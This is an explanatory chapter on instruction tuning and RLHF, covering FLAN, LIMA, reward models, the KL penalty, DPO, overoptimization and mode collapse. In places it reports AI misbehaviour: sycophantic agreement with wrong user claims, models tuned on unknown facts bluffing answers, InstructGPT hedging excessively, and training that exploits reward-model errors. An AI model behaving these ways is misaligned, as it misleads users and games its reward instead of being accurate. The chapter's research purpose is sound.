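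Instruction tuning became popular in 2021, when several groups rewrote research datasets as plain instructions. Wei, Bosma and colleagues at Google did this with 62 datasets in *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners* (2021), writing ten instruction templates for each. They grouped the datasets into 12 clusters by type of task, such as translation or sentiment analysis. To find out whether a model could follow instructions for a new type of task, they tuned a 137-billion-parameter base model on all the clusters but one, then tested it on the one they had left out.

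The tuned model, FLAN, outperformed the larger GPT-3 on 20 of 25 datasets when neither had any examples in the prompt. Those 20 included all four sets of factual questions that the models had to answer from memory, although FLAN's tuning had excluded that type of task. GPT-3 had different training data, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of tuning, but FLAN also outperformed its own base model on most datasets.

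When Wei and colleagues tuned the model on the same inputs and outputs without instructions, it did much worse on new tasks than when the instructions were included. Instruction tuning helped little with tasks already phrased as unfinished sentences, which a base model can handle as they are. It also made models with eight billion parameters or fewer worse at new types of task.

### How little tuning it takes

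FLAN's tuning drew on up to 30,000 examples per dataset. In *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) tuned a LLaMA model with 65 billion parameters on only 1,000 examples in total. They took 750 from sites such as Stack Exchange and wikiHow and wrote most of the rest themselves, keeping the answers uniform in style and the questions varied. Crowd workers compared LIMA's responses with those of other models on 300 new prompts and judged LIMA's equal or better in 43% of comparisons with GPT-4 and 65% of comparisons with DaVinci003, an OpenAI model trained with RLHF to give answers that people prefer.

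This led Zhou and colleagues to propose the superficial alignment hypothesis, that a model learns almost all its knowledge and abilities as a base model, and that later training teaches it "which subdistribution of formats should be used" with users. In the Australian example, later training would shift probability from further questions to the four cities without changing the cities' ranking by probability.

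Lin and colleagues looked for this pattern token by token. They had the chat version of Llama 2 answer 1,000 instructions with greedy decoding. At every position, they gave the base version the same preceding text and checked how it ranked the token the chat version had chosen. On average, 77.7% of the chosen tokens were also the base model's first choice, and 92.2% were among its top three. The tokens that ranked lower mostly expressed style or caution, such as "Thank", "However" and "sorry", and were more common near the start of an answer. Two other pairs of models, in which the tuned version was trained without RLHF, gave similar results.

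These percentages make tuning look more superficial than it may be. The base model was always continuing text the chat model had written, and an opening like "Thank you for asking!" makes an answer far more likely than another question. The count also gives a polite opening the same weight as the name of a capital city. If tuning had moved Canberra ahead of Sydney, Canberra would still count among the base model's top three tokens, even though the answer had changed from false to true.

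Lin and colleagues also tried prompting base models instead of tuning them. They put a general instruction and three carefully styled sample answers before each question. With this prompt, strong base models matched or surpassed some tuned versions in ratings by another model.

An and colleagues tuned models on answers alone, without the instructions that prompted them, a method they call Response Tuning. Only the marker for the assistant's turn precedes each answer. They then tested the tuned models on ordinary instructions. For Llama 3.1 8B, human raters accepted 87–97% of the responses, depending on the set of answers used in training, compared with 93–99% after normal instruction tuning. The raters rejected 95% of the base model's responses. When they compared the two kinds of tuning, they called most pairs a tie but preferred normal tuning in most of the others, often because its responses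 were in a format that better suited the request.

Base models must therefore already be able to connect a question with a suitable answer. An and colleagues suggest they may have learned this from training on question-and-answer sites. This seems to conflict with FLAN, which needed instructions in training to do well, but the two studies used different tasks, and An and colleagues used much newer base models. Even a Gemma 2 model with two billion parameters gave acceptable responses 84% of the time, so FLAN's trouble with small models doesn't seem to extend to everyday requests.

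### Whether tuning changes only style

Judging which of two responses is better can reward style over accuracy. Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024), in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, tuned one copy of Llama 3 8B on LIMA's 1,000 examples and another on 1,000 worked mathematics problems. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the LIMA copy got 14.7% right and the mathematics copy 46.5%. Yet when GPT-4o compared the answers using the LIMA study's judging prompt, it rated the LIMA copy's answer better in 84.4% of cases and the mathematics copy's in 0.24%.

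They also sorted the errors by type. Models learned the required format from about 100 examples, but kept making fewer reasoning errors as the number of examples rose into the thousands. This is evidence against the claim that a small set of examples is enough for everything, but it doesn't show whether the extra examples taught new skills or made existing ones easier to use.

Chen, Perin and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment*, separated the two in a different way. They trained Llama 2 base models to match the chat versions' probabilities by adjusting only the lists of numbers the models store for each token, leaving the part that processes the context unchanged. On average, this recovered 58% of the chat models' improvement on GSM8K and 78% on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions.

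When asked for the total cost of some pastries, the base model added up the prices per dozen and ignored the quantities. With the new token lists, it worked in steps and correctly found the three amounts, $204, $160 and $330, but gave their sum as $894. The fully tuned model gave the correct total, $694. The structured layout brought the model closer to the answer but didn't make its arithmetic reliable. The TruthfulQA figures are harder to interpret because an answer had to be both true and informative to count, so some of the gain may come from answering the question at all.

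*Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues, 2026) defines the hypothesis more exactly, by measuring how long a program must be added to a model to reach a given score. The program includes any prompts, training examples or new weights. A program of 4,358 bits, about 545 bytes, raised the accuracy of the largest OLMo 3 base model on GSM8K to 72.2%. None of the base models tested had scored above 29.6% on its own. Reaching a base model's best score sometimes took megabytes or gigabytes. After full tuning, about a kilobyte was enough, although the tuning data had included practice problems for the same benchmark.

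On this definition, a change is superficial if it takes little information to make, whatever its effect. The change produced by a short instruction to work in steps would qualify, even if it corrected thousands of wrong answers. Vergara-Browne and colleagues can therefore accept the finding that more examples keep improving accuracy and still defend the hypothesis. But their version does not support the popular summary that tuning affects only style.

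Studies of models' internal parts suggest that tuning can change a model's answer without changing the facts it stores. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) compares the base and tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B when the prompt contains a wrong answer. The parts that retrieve the correct answer worked almost identically in both versions, but the ten strongest parts that carry the opinion stated in the prompt had more than twice as much effect after tuning. If a user asserts that Sydney is Australia's capital, a tuned model may be more likely to agree than the base model, even though its weights store the right answer equally well.

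### Why imitation can teach a model to guess

The loss for instruction tuning compares the model's probabilities with a reference answer, regardless of whether the model's weights contain the fact. Suppose a training pair asks where the town of Benedict is and gives the answer "Hubbard County". A model that has already learned this might give the answer a probability of 90%, for a loss of 0.1. A model that has never encountered the fact might give it 0.1%, for a loss of 6.9, and the correction is then much larger. Training can reduce that loss by storing the new fact. It can also make the model more likely to name a specific place whenever a question calls for one, and less likely to answer "I don't know". Across thousands of confident reference answers, this general habit may be easier to learn than the individual facts.

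Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, tested this idea on PaLM 2-S, a Google base model. They used short factual questions, such as who founded an organization or where a town is. To estimate what the model already knew, they collected 170 answers to each question, using ten prompts and both greedy decoding and sampling. They called a fact unknown if all 170 answers were wrong, which happened for 36% of the questions. They then tuned the model on training sets of equal size with different shares of unknown facts, and tested the tuned models on other questions.

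The models learned the unknown facts much more slowly than the known ones. Accuracy was highest after 5 to 10 passes through the training set, when the models had learned most of the known facts and few of the unknown ones. When half the training facts were unknown, accuracy on new questions fell from 43.0% at that point to 38.8% after 50 passes, when the model had memorized all the training facts. The drop was larger when all the training facts were unknown. In that case, accuracy on test questions that the base model had always answered correctly with greedy decoding fell from 95.6% to 55.8%.

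A simple equation fitted the results well:

accuracy (%) = 36.9 + 7.3 × K − 8.3 × U

K and U are the shares of the training set made up of known and unknown facts that the model has learned so far. Learning an unknown fact thus did slightly more harm than learning a known one did good. Stopping training early avoided most of the harm, as did removing the unknown facts or replacing their answers with "I don't know".

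The experiment also bears on the argument about style. Gekhman and colleagues tuned one copy of the model on facts the base model always got right, and another on facts it got right only under some prompts. The second copy scored 43.6% on new questions, against 40.5% for the first, and nearly all of that gain came from facts the base model had recalled unreliably. Both copies were tuned on the same number of examples in the same format, so a difference in style can't explain the gain. Tuning had made it easier for the model to use what it already knew.

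### Forgetting or bluffing?

*Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues, 2026) repeated Gekhman and colleagues' single-model experiment with Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.1 models. The test covered only facts that the base model reliably knew and that weren't in the training set. In the smallest Qwen model, accuracy on these facts reached 93% and then fell by about 15 percentage points as the model learned the unknown facts in its training set. Accuracy did not fall this way when the training set contained only known facts.

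The effect was smaller with Alpaca, a more typical set of instructions and answers. Accuracy on known facts ended 7.4 points below the highest level in any run, but only 2.6 points below where it started.

Kaplan and colleagues doubt that imitation is the main cause. They taught models invented facts about places with either realistic names, such as "Bergadena", or codes, such as "Loc_fcfb42". If models were just learning to answer without knowledge, both kinds should do similar harm. Realistic names caused more forgetting as the number of facts grew, while even a million facts about codes caused almost none. The new facts seem to interfere with stored facts about similar names. Penalizing the model for moving away from its earlier output distribution reduced the accuracy loss from about 15 points to 2, and the model still learned the new facts.

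This is good evidence about forgetting, but it doesn't rule out that imitation also teaches bluffing. Every test question was about something the base model had known, so the experiment couldn't show how tuning affects responses to questions the model could never have answered.

Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026), in *Stick to What You Know*, came closer to testing that. They split the answers in a real instruction dataset into separate claims and estimated which claims the base model, Qwen3 4B, could recall. They edited the answers to contain only known claims, only unknown claims, or equal numbers of each. Every version had the same prompts and the same 302 refusals. Models tuned on these versions wrote biographies of 500 people, and a fact-checking program compared each claim with Wikipedia.

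| Known claims in training | Biographies refused | Claims supported | Number of supported claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 214 | 51.8% | 2,679 |
| 50% | 13 | 39.5% | 4,268 |
| 0% | 4 | 39.1% | 3,680 |

The model tuned only on known claims refused far more often, although its training set contained no more refusals than the others. This fits the idea that training a model on answers beyond its knowledge teaches it to answer even when it doesn't know. The percentage of supported claims excludes refusals, so the gain in accuracy may come largely from refusing to answer about obscure people. The model also gave far fewer correct facts in total. A model tuned on an even mix of known and unknown claims was about as inaccurate as one tuned on no known claims, so removing only some of the unknown claims may not help much.

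## Reinforcement learning from human feedback: favouring what raters prefer

Instruction tuning depends on someone writing a good answer to every training prompt. Choosing the better of two answers is usually quicker and takes less skill. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare answers that the model has written, and further training makes the kinds of answer they prefer more likely.

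### From backflips to InstructGPT

Researchers first developed the method on simulated robots and Atari games. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) describes how to train programs to do things that people can recognize but can't easily demonstrate or define, such as a backflip. The researchers showed contractors pairs of video clips, each one or two seconds long, and asked which was better. One neural network learned to predict these choices, and a second learned behaviour that the first scored highly. Training the backflip took about an hour of human feedback. People judged less than 1% of what the programs did, because the first network could score the rest.

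OpenAI then used the method on language models, at first mainly for summaries. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, extended it to instructions of every kind. They hired about 40 contractors and turned GPT-3 into a model called InstructGPT in three stages:

1. The researchers instruction-tuned GPT-3 on about 13,000 prompts, with sample answers written by the contractors.
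2. For about 33,000 prompts, the contractors ranked between four and nine of the model's answers. A ranking of nine answers without ties gives 36 pairs, and the researchers trained a reward model on these pairs.
3. The tuned model wrote answers to about 31,000 prompts, the reward model scored them, and the training program adjusted the tuned model's weights to raise the scores. No human judged these answers.

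The contractors preferred answers from the largest InstructGPT model to those from GPT-3 in 85% of comparisons, and in 71% when GPT-3 had worked examples in its prompt. They even preferred an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to GPT-3 with 175 billion. They preferred InstructGPT to a GPT-3 model tuned on the FLAN datasets in 78% of comparisons. Ouyang and colleagues attribute this partly to FLAN's emphasis on tasks that are easy to score, such as classification, whereas most customers wanted open-ended writing or ideas.

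Some tasks, such as summarizing a document, call for using only the information in the prompt. On these, InstructGPT made up content in 21% of its answers, compared with 41% for GPT-3. RLHF may not be the reason for this improvement. OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions*, the announcement from January 2022, gives 17% for InstructGPT but only 8% for a version that had just the first stage of training, so the later stages seem to have undone part of the improvement. On TruthfulQA, the set of questions that invite misconceptions, the improvement came after the first stage, which left the score at about 21%, close to GPT-3's 22%. The full training raised it to 41%.

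The contractors' instructions affected which answers they rewarded. Ouyang and colleagues told them to put helpfulness above truthfulness when ranking answers for training, but to put truthfulness first in the final evaluation. The contractors were also told to reward humility about uncertain matters, which the researchers suspected made the model hedge too much. For example, when asked about firing a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, InstructGPT wrote that there was no way to predict the result accurately.

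### The reward model

A reward model is a language model with a different last step. It takes in a prompt and an answer and produces a single number, the reward, instead of a logit for every token. Its training uses the Bradley-Terry formula, which dates from 1952:

P(rater prefers A to B) = exp(reward of A) / [exp(reward of A) + exp(reward of B)]

This formula is the softmax with two candidates. Christiano and colleagues compare it to chess ratings, where the gap between two players' ratings gives the chance that one beats the other. If two answers have equal rewards, the formula predicts that raters will choose each one half the time. If the gap is 1, it predicts that they will choose the higher-scoring answer 73% of the time, and if the gap is 2, 88% of the time. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the formula assigns to the rater's actual choice.

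Suppose many raters compare "Canberra" with "Sydney" as the capital of Australia, and 73% choose Canberra. The average loss is then lowest when Canberra's reward is 1 higher than Sydney's. If 73% choose Sydney instead, it is lowest when Sydney's reward is 1 higher. Some raters may check an atlas first, but the training data records only their choices.

InstructGPT's contractors agreed with one another on about 73% of comparisons. To see how well reward models generalize, Ouyang and colleagues trained them on some contractors' choices and tested them on choices by the others. The reward models predicted 72% of the training group's choices and 70% of the other contractors' choices, so they predicted a contractor's choice about as well as another contractor would.

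### The KL penalty

If training only maximized the reward, the ideal model would always give the highest-scoring answer. Asked for a poem, it would write the same poem every time. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, point out that this would be true even if the reward captured human preferences perfectly. The reward model is also less reliable on text that differs greatly from the answers it was trained on.

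RLHF therefore includes a KL penalty, a cost that grows as the trained model's distribution moves away from that of the instruction-tuned model it started from. Training tries to maximize the average, over the answers the new model writes, of

reward − β × log(new probability / old probability)

The average of the logarithm is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence. It is zero if the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. The number β sets how much each unit of divergence costs. (Ouyang and colleagues also mixed in some of GPT-3's original text-prediction training, because RLHF alone made the model worse at several standard tests.)

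Suppose each of the four Australian cities is a whole answer, β is 0.5, and the reward is 1 for Canberra and 0 for the others. The starting distribution has an average reward of 0.34 and no penalty. Giving Canberra all the probability raises the reward to 1, but the KL divergence is then 1.06, which leaves 0.47 after the penalty. Giving Canberra 80% and shrinking the others in proportion leaves 0.58, the best possible trade-off.

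### The ideal result

That optimum follows from a general formula. Define a target probability for every answer:

target = old probability × exp(reward / β) / Z

Z is the sum of old probability × exp(reward / β) over all possible answers, and dividing by it makes the targets add up to one. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

reward = β × log(target / old probability) + β × log Z

Substituting this for the reward in the quantity that training maximizes cancels the old probability and leaves

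β × log Z − β × log(new probability / target)

The first term doesn't depend on the new distribution. The second, averaged over the model's answers, is β times the KL divergence between the new distribution and the target. That divergence can't be negative, and it is zero only if the two distributions are identical. The best new distribution is therefore the target, so the new probability of an answer is proportional to its old probability times exp(reward / β). *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) includes a similar short proof.

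In the Australian example, a reward of 1 with a β of 0.5 multiplies the favoured city's share by exp(2), or about 7.39, before the division by Z.

| Answer | Before | Raters favour Canberra | Raters favour Sydney |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sydney | 51% | 16% | 89% |
| Canberra | 34% | 80% | 8% |
| Melbourne | 11% | 4% | 3% |
| Perth | 3% | 1% | 1% |

The same formula produces both results, and which one the model learns depends on what the raters know. Unlike temperature, top-k and top-p, the formula can reverse the order of the candidates, because it adds reward / β to an answer's logit. Here it adds 2, which is more than Sydney's initial lead of 0.4 over Canberra. Any β below 2.5 would have put Canberra first.

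Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) argue in *Direct Preference Optimization* that a model should know about a misconception held by half the population but shouldn't assert it half the time. They give this as a reason for preference training. Such training can achieve this if raters recognize the misconception, but if most of them share it, training will make the model assert it more often.

Korbak and colleagues interpret the formula as Bayesian inference, the standard method for updating beliefs on evidence. The old distribution is the prior, exp(reward / β) is the weight of the evidence, and the new distribution is the posterior. The prior odds of Canberra against Sydney are 0.67 to 1, and multiplying them by 7.39 gives posterior odds of 4.95 to 1. This is an unusual sense of "evidence", because it concerns which answers earn a high reward, not which city is the capital.

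On this interpretation, training can go wrong in two ways. The target may be wrong because the reward doesn't match what the developers want, or training may fail to reach the target. If the developers want true answers, Sydney's 89% is the result of a wrong target, and more accurate training wouldn't help.

### Why real training only comes close

Z is easy to calculate for four cities, but a real prompt has far too many possible answers to add up. RLHF programs therefore work from samples, usually with an algorithm called proximal policy optimization (PPO). The model writes an answer, the reward model scores it, and the program makes the answer's tokens more likely if the score was better than expected and less likely if it was worse. PPO keeps each of these changes small. A good answer that the model never writes during training gets no direct boost. The model uses the same weights for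 every prompt, so a change that improves one answer can alter others.

InstructGPT was trained with β = 0.02, so at the optimum a reward advantage of 1 would multiply an answer's probability by exp(50), about 5 × 10²¹. The optimal model would put almost all its probability on a few top-scoring answers. Training used 256,000 sampled answers, about eight per prompt, so it almost certainly stopped far short of that optimum.

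Direct preference optimization (DPO), the method that Rafailov and colleagues proposed, needs neither a separate reward model nor new samples during training. It uses the same formula in reverse. If a model is the ideal result for some reward, its probabilities reveal what that reward was:

reward = β × log(new probability / old probability) + β × log Z

Z is the same for every answer to a given prompt, and the Bradley-Terry formula uses only the difference between two rewards, so Z cancels. When raters favour Canberra in the example, its probability is multiplied by 2.31 and Sydney's by 0.31. The ratio of the two factors is 7.39, its logarithm is 2, and multiplying by β gives a reward gap of 1. The model's probabilities thus imply that raters choose Canberra over Sydney 73% of the time. DPO adjusts the weights directly until such implied preferences fit the raters' choices as well as possible.

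Rafailov and colleagues found that DPO performed at least as well as RLHF with PPO and was much simpler to run. They tested models of up to six billion parameters on summarisation, dialogue and controlling the sentiment of a text.

### Too much of a good score

A reward model only estimates what people prefer, and training can exploit its errors. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this effect in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Collecting enough human judgements would have cost too much, so they used a reward model with six billion parameters, the "gold" model, in place of human raters to label 100,000 pairs of answers. They trained smaller reward models on most of these labels, optimized language models against the smaller ones, and tracked how the gold model scored the resulting answers.

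The gold score first rose and then fell, while the smaller model's score kept climbing. For reinforcement learning, the gold score fitted the curve

gold score = d × (a − b × log d)

Here d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, and a and b are constants for each experiment. The score peaks where log d equals a/b − 1. When d is 2.7 times its value at the peak, the model scores no better than the starting model. More comparisons and larger reward models led to higher gold scores. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the reward models were barely better than chance.

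Gao and colleagues also tested best-of-n sampling, which generates n answers and keeps the one with the highest reward, without changing the weights. With this method, the gold score followed a slightly different curve, d × (a − b × d). They chose this formula using data for up to 1,000 answers per prompt, and it correctly predicted the results for 60,000.

The KL penalty slowed the model's movement away from its starting point, but at any given distance the gold score was the same with or without it. Stopping training early would have had the same effect. Gao and colleagues warned that this finding might depend on their settings, and ran their other reinforcement-learning experiments without a penalty.

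DPO has the same problem, even though it doesn't use a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found the same rise and fall in DPO and related methods, using GPT-4's judgements in place of a gold score. The same formula fitted the results well.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, worked out how far it is worth going with a given amount of data. With M comparisons and a permitted KL divergence of K, the achievable gain grows roughly as

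√(the smaller of log M and K)

They tested the part of the law that concerns M with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and up to 300,000 comparisons, and it fitted the results closely. Returns from extra comparisons diminish quickly. In this simplest form of the law, going from 3,000 to 300,000 comparisons raises the achievable gain by only about a quarter. That increase in comparisons also justifies only 4.6 more units of KL divergence, and going further risks exploiting errors in the reward model.

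All these experiments measure how highly a judge rates a model's answers. If the gold model scored "Sydney" highest, the trained model would have to name the wrong capital to get a perfect gold score.

### Adjusting the strength after training

Finding a good β normally means training several models and comparing them. Liu, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Decoding-time Realignment of Language Models*, showed how to vary it afterwards. Their program runs the models from before and after preference training side by side and mixes their logits for every token:

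mixed logit = λ × new logit + (1 − λ) × old logit

A λ of 0 gives the old model and a λ of 1 the new one. Values in between weaken the effect of preference training, and values above 1 exaggerate it. For whole answers, the result is exactly what the ideal formula would give with β / λ in place of β. Mixing token by token only approximates this for longer answers. In the Australian example, changing λ has the following effect on Canberra's probability:

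| λ | If raters favoured Canberra | If raters favoured Sydney |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 34% | 34% |
| 0.5 | 59% | 18% |
| 1 | 80% | 8% |
| 2 | 97% | 1% |

Liu and colleagues tested the method on summaries of Reddit posts, with another model as judge. The mixed models performed much like models retrained from scratch with the corresponding β, even when λ was well above 1. The judge preferred summaries produced with a larger λ, which showed that the original β had been too high.

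In another demonstration, a model had to turn a list of arguments about student debt into prose without adding anything. With λ near 0, it added a claim about low-income borrowers that wasn't in the list. With λ at 2, it kept to the arguments, but at 5 it copied them word for word and inserted stray characters. Here the reward had penalized additions, so a moderate increase in λ helped. This is a single example, so it doesn't show how often the method prevents such additions.

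A developer can change λ without retraining, as with temperature, but the effect of λ depends on what the raters rewarded. Running two models doubles the time and memory needed. *Flexible Realignment of Language Models* (2025) avoids this by training a single model to reproduce the mixed probabilities.

### Preference training in 2026

Preference training is now one of several uses of reinforcement learning on language models, alongside training with rewards from fact-checking programs and from tests of mathematics and code. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still teaches the three stages of InstructGPT, but describes them as a continuing process in which developers update the comparisons, the reward models and the test prompts. Another language model often makes the comparisons, so collecting many of them is cheap, but the trained model may inherit the judging model's biases.

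*Rufus-Air* (September 2026), an openly published recipe, shows how little new human work the process can require. Its developers took prompts from an existing public dataset and scored the model's answers with Skywork-Reward-V2, a reward model that anyone can download. They chose reinforcement learning over DPO so that the reward would apply to the model's current answers instead of a fixed set of old ones. They also subtracted a length penalty from the reward.

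Many developers now use rubrics, lists of criteria against which a model scores each answer. Human preferences can still influence the reward indirectly. *Evolving Support Priorities in Empathetic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a model that writes rubrics for emotional-support conversations and is rewarded when its rubric gives a higher score to the reply that people preferred. *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (2026) examines how to combine the scores from separate criteria. Over-optimization remains an open problem, and *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) aims to limit it. A rubric can include factual accuracy, but a judge model without access to sources can check it only against what it learned in training.

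## What tuning did to variety, confidence and truthfulness

Instruction tuning and RLHF raise the probability of responses that people want, which lowers the probability of all others. Many of the responses that become less likely are useless, such as replying to a question with another question. But many requests have thousands of good answers, and a tuned model may give the same one repeatedly. *Verbalized Sampling* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which five requests for a joke about coffee all produce the same joke. Researchers call this mode collapse, after the statistical term for the most common value. The forum post *Mysteries of mode collapse* was an early description of it in GPT models.

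### Fewer different answers

Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, measured the effect of RLHF separately from instruction tuning. They tuned a seven-billion-parameter LLaMA model to summarize Reddit posts, then trained a copy further with RLHF. Each version wrote 16 summaries of each of 500 posts at a temperature of 1. The RLHF version's summaries of the same post shared much more wording, and their embeddings (lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning) were much more alike. A third measure, based on contradictions between summaries, showed no real difference.

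GPT-4, used as a judge, rated the RLHF summaries higher, even for news articles, which were not part of the training. The gain in quality therefore came with a loss of variety. Increasing the KL penalty, which keeps the model closer to the instruction-tuned version, lowered both quality and variety in this experiment. Kirk and colleagues saw no meaningful loss of variety in answers to general instructions, but they suspected that their measures, designed for short texts, don't work well on long answers.

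West and Potts (2025) compared the Llama 3.1 base models with four tuned versions in *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity*. When asked for a random whole number from 0 to 10, the tuned models strongly favoured 7. The base models also chose 7 most often, but by a much smaller margin. When the models wrote ten numbers in a row, the tuned ones avoided repeats, as people do when they try to look random, but truly random sequences of that length most often contain three repeats.

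Predictability is a disadvantage in some games. In one test, models played hide-and-seek, hiding from a program that could read their probabilities and search the most likely spot. A perfectly random player would win about 86% of rounds. The base model with 70 billion parameters won 75.5%, and Meta's own tuned version won 31%. In a small poetry contest, human judges found the base models' poems the most original, though tuned models tended to write more pleasant ones.

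Counting sampled answers gives only an estimate of a model's probabilities. Ansari (2026), in *3, 7, 14, 17, 42*, calculated them directly, by multiplying the probabilities of the tokens that spell each number and the probability that the model then stops. Without the last factor, the probability of "1" would include every answer that begins with a 1, such as "17". For requests for a random number from 1 to 30, Ansari measured the distance from a uniform distribution:

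distance = ½ × Σ |P(n) − 1/30|

This is the share of probability that would have to move to make all 30 numbers equally likely. It is zero for a perfectly even spread and 0.967 if one number has all the probability. The distance grew in all 15 pairs of base and tuned models, of which these are five:

| Model | Distance before tuning | Distance after tuning | Favourite before | Favourite after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
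| Gemma 3 4B | 0.135 | 0.966 | 5 | 17 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 0.445 | 0.960 | 17 | 15 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.107 | 0.623 | 25 | 14 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 0.063 | 0.520 | 19 | 17 |
| SmolLM2 1.7B | 0.145 | 0.260 | 17 | 17 |

The tuned models also rarely picked round numbers. For numbers up to 100, the typical base model picked multiples of ten about 92% as often as it would if every number were equally likely, while the typical tuned model almost never picked them. Sampling settings contributed little. At a temperature of 1, adding a top-p of 0.95 typically increased the distance by only 0.035. These results cover only models with up to eight billion parameters. The base models also needed a different prompt format, but that is unlikely to explain gaps this large and consistent.

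### Do different models give the same answers?

Switching between assistants would not add variety if they all converged on the same few ideas. In *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), Jiang, Chai and colleagues collected 26,000 open-ended requests from real conversations and gave 100 of them to more than 70 models, 50 times each. They compared answers by the similarity of their embeddings, where 1 means identical. In 79% of cases, one model's answers to a request had an average similarity above 0.8. The average similarity between different models' answers ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. Two Qwen models wrote identical mottos for a self-help page.

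Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, argue that these numbers need a better comparison. Answers to unrelated requests have a similarity of about 0.11, which makes 0.8 look extreme. But two answers to the same request share a topic and a format even if their ideas differ. When they compared pairs of answers with different ideas, such as a metaphor of time as a river and one of time as a thief, the typical similarity was already 0.70 to 0.72, and between 20% and 32% of the pairs exceeded 0.8. The original same-request pairs exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often, so there is still an effect, but it is much smaller than it first appeared.

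Jiang and colleagues used metaphors about time as their main illustration. In a new test of 15 models, 80.5% of answers compared time to a river. People have made that comparison since antiquity, though, and neither study has usable data on how often they would make it when given the same request. Jiang and colleagues also compared finished assistants with one another, so their figures don't show how much of the similarity comes from tuning.

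### Why variety falls

The ideal RLHF formula multiplies each answer's old probability by a factor that depends on its reward. Jokes with equal rewards therefore keep their old proportions, so the formula doesn't predict a loss of variety among equally good answers. If one joke becomes much more common than the others, something must be favouring it.

*Verbalized Sampling* proposes that raters like familiar text. Suppose the reward consists of an answer's real quality plus a bonus for being typical, which the paper represents by the logarithm of the answer's probability under the base model:

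reward = quality + α × log(old probability)

Putting this reward into the RLHF formula gives

new probability ∝ (old probability)^γ × exp(quality / β), where γ = 1 + α/β

For answers of equal quality, this has the same effect as lowering the temperature to 1/γ. Suppose a base model assigns three equally good jokes probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%. If α equals β, then γ is 2 and the new probabilities are 66%, 24% and 11%. If α is five times β, then γ is 6 and the leading joke gets 95%. If the KL penalty is weak, even a mild preference for familiar text can make the model give the same answer nearly every time.

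To test for such a taste, the researchers took 6,874 pairs of answers that human raters had marked as equally correct. The raters tended to give higher helpfulness scores to the answer that was more probable under a base model, with an estimated α of 0.57 using one base model and 0.65 using another. But equally correct answers can differ in clarity or completeness, and clear writing may be more predictable, so some of the apparent taste for the familiar could be a preference for better writing.

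This can't be the whole explanation either. Raising every probability to the same power, as temperature does, preserves their order, yet the most probable number changed after tuning in 12 of Ansari's 15 models. Gemma 3 4B's base version gave 17 slightly less than an equal share of the probability, and the tuned version gave it 99.96%. Punctuation use can also shift in either direction. Freeburg (2026), in *The Last Fingerprint*, counted 10.6 em dashes per thousand words in essays by GPT-4.1. The base version of Llama 3.1 8B used 0.5, and Meta's tuned version used none. Freeburg attributes such differences to how each company tunes its models, but tested only one base model.

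Some of the loss occurs before any rater is involved. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) tested OLMo 2 at each published training stage by prompting it to sample from specified distributions. The average distance from the requested distribution was 0.236 for the base model, 0.321 after instruction tuning, 0.411 after DPO and 0.442 after final reinforcement learning. A version of Mistral 7B tuned without RLHF also did considerably worse than its base model.

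Instruction tuning may narrow a model's answers because it usually gives one reference answer per prompt. If the reference is a single joke, the loss penalizes every other joke. Sha, Tan and Simchi-Levi (2026) tested this in *When Reasoning Narrows the Move*, using tic-tac-toe and three variants, where a program can work out every optimal move. They trained copies of Qwen3-8B, itself already instruction-tuned, on either one optimal move per position or all of them. The copies trained on one move per position became much more repetitive, while the others kept more of their variety.

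Better play naturally leaves fewer moves to choose from, so Sha and colleagues calculated how much variety is possible at a given accuracy. If k of the n legal moves are optimal and the model picks an optimal one with probability p, the highest possible entropy is

h(p) + p × log₂ k + (1 − p) × log₂(n − k)

Here h(p) is the entropy of a two-way choice with probabilities p and 1 − p. With eight legal moves, three of them optimal, and an accuracy of 80%, the limit is 2.45 bits. A model that always made the same good move when right and the same bad move when wrong would have an entropy of only 0.72 bits. Models trained on one move per position fell well below the limit, often in the first few passes through the data and before they played well. Most of this loss of variety did not improve accuracy.

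### What a higher temperature can't restore

Preference training can act like a lower temperature, but raising the temperature may not reverse it. Sha and colleagues measured the entropy of Qwen3-8B's complete games before and after extra training on single moves. Raising the temperature from 0.3 to 0.8 added 0.73 to the entropy before the extra training but only 0.09 after it. Raising it further to 1.3 added another 0.48 before the training and 0.06 after it.

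Gemma's high probability for 17 shows why the gains can be so small. Suppose each number is a single token, with 17 at 99.96% and the other 29 sharing the remaining 0.04% equally. At a temperature of 2, the model would still produce 17 about 90% of the time. At 4, the figure would drop to 36%, but a temperature that high would also make the many thousands of tokens that aren't numbers more likely.

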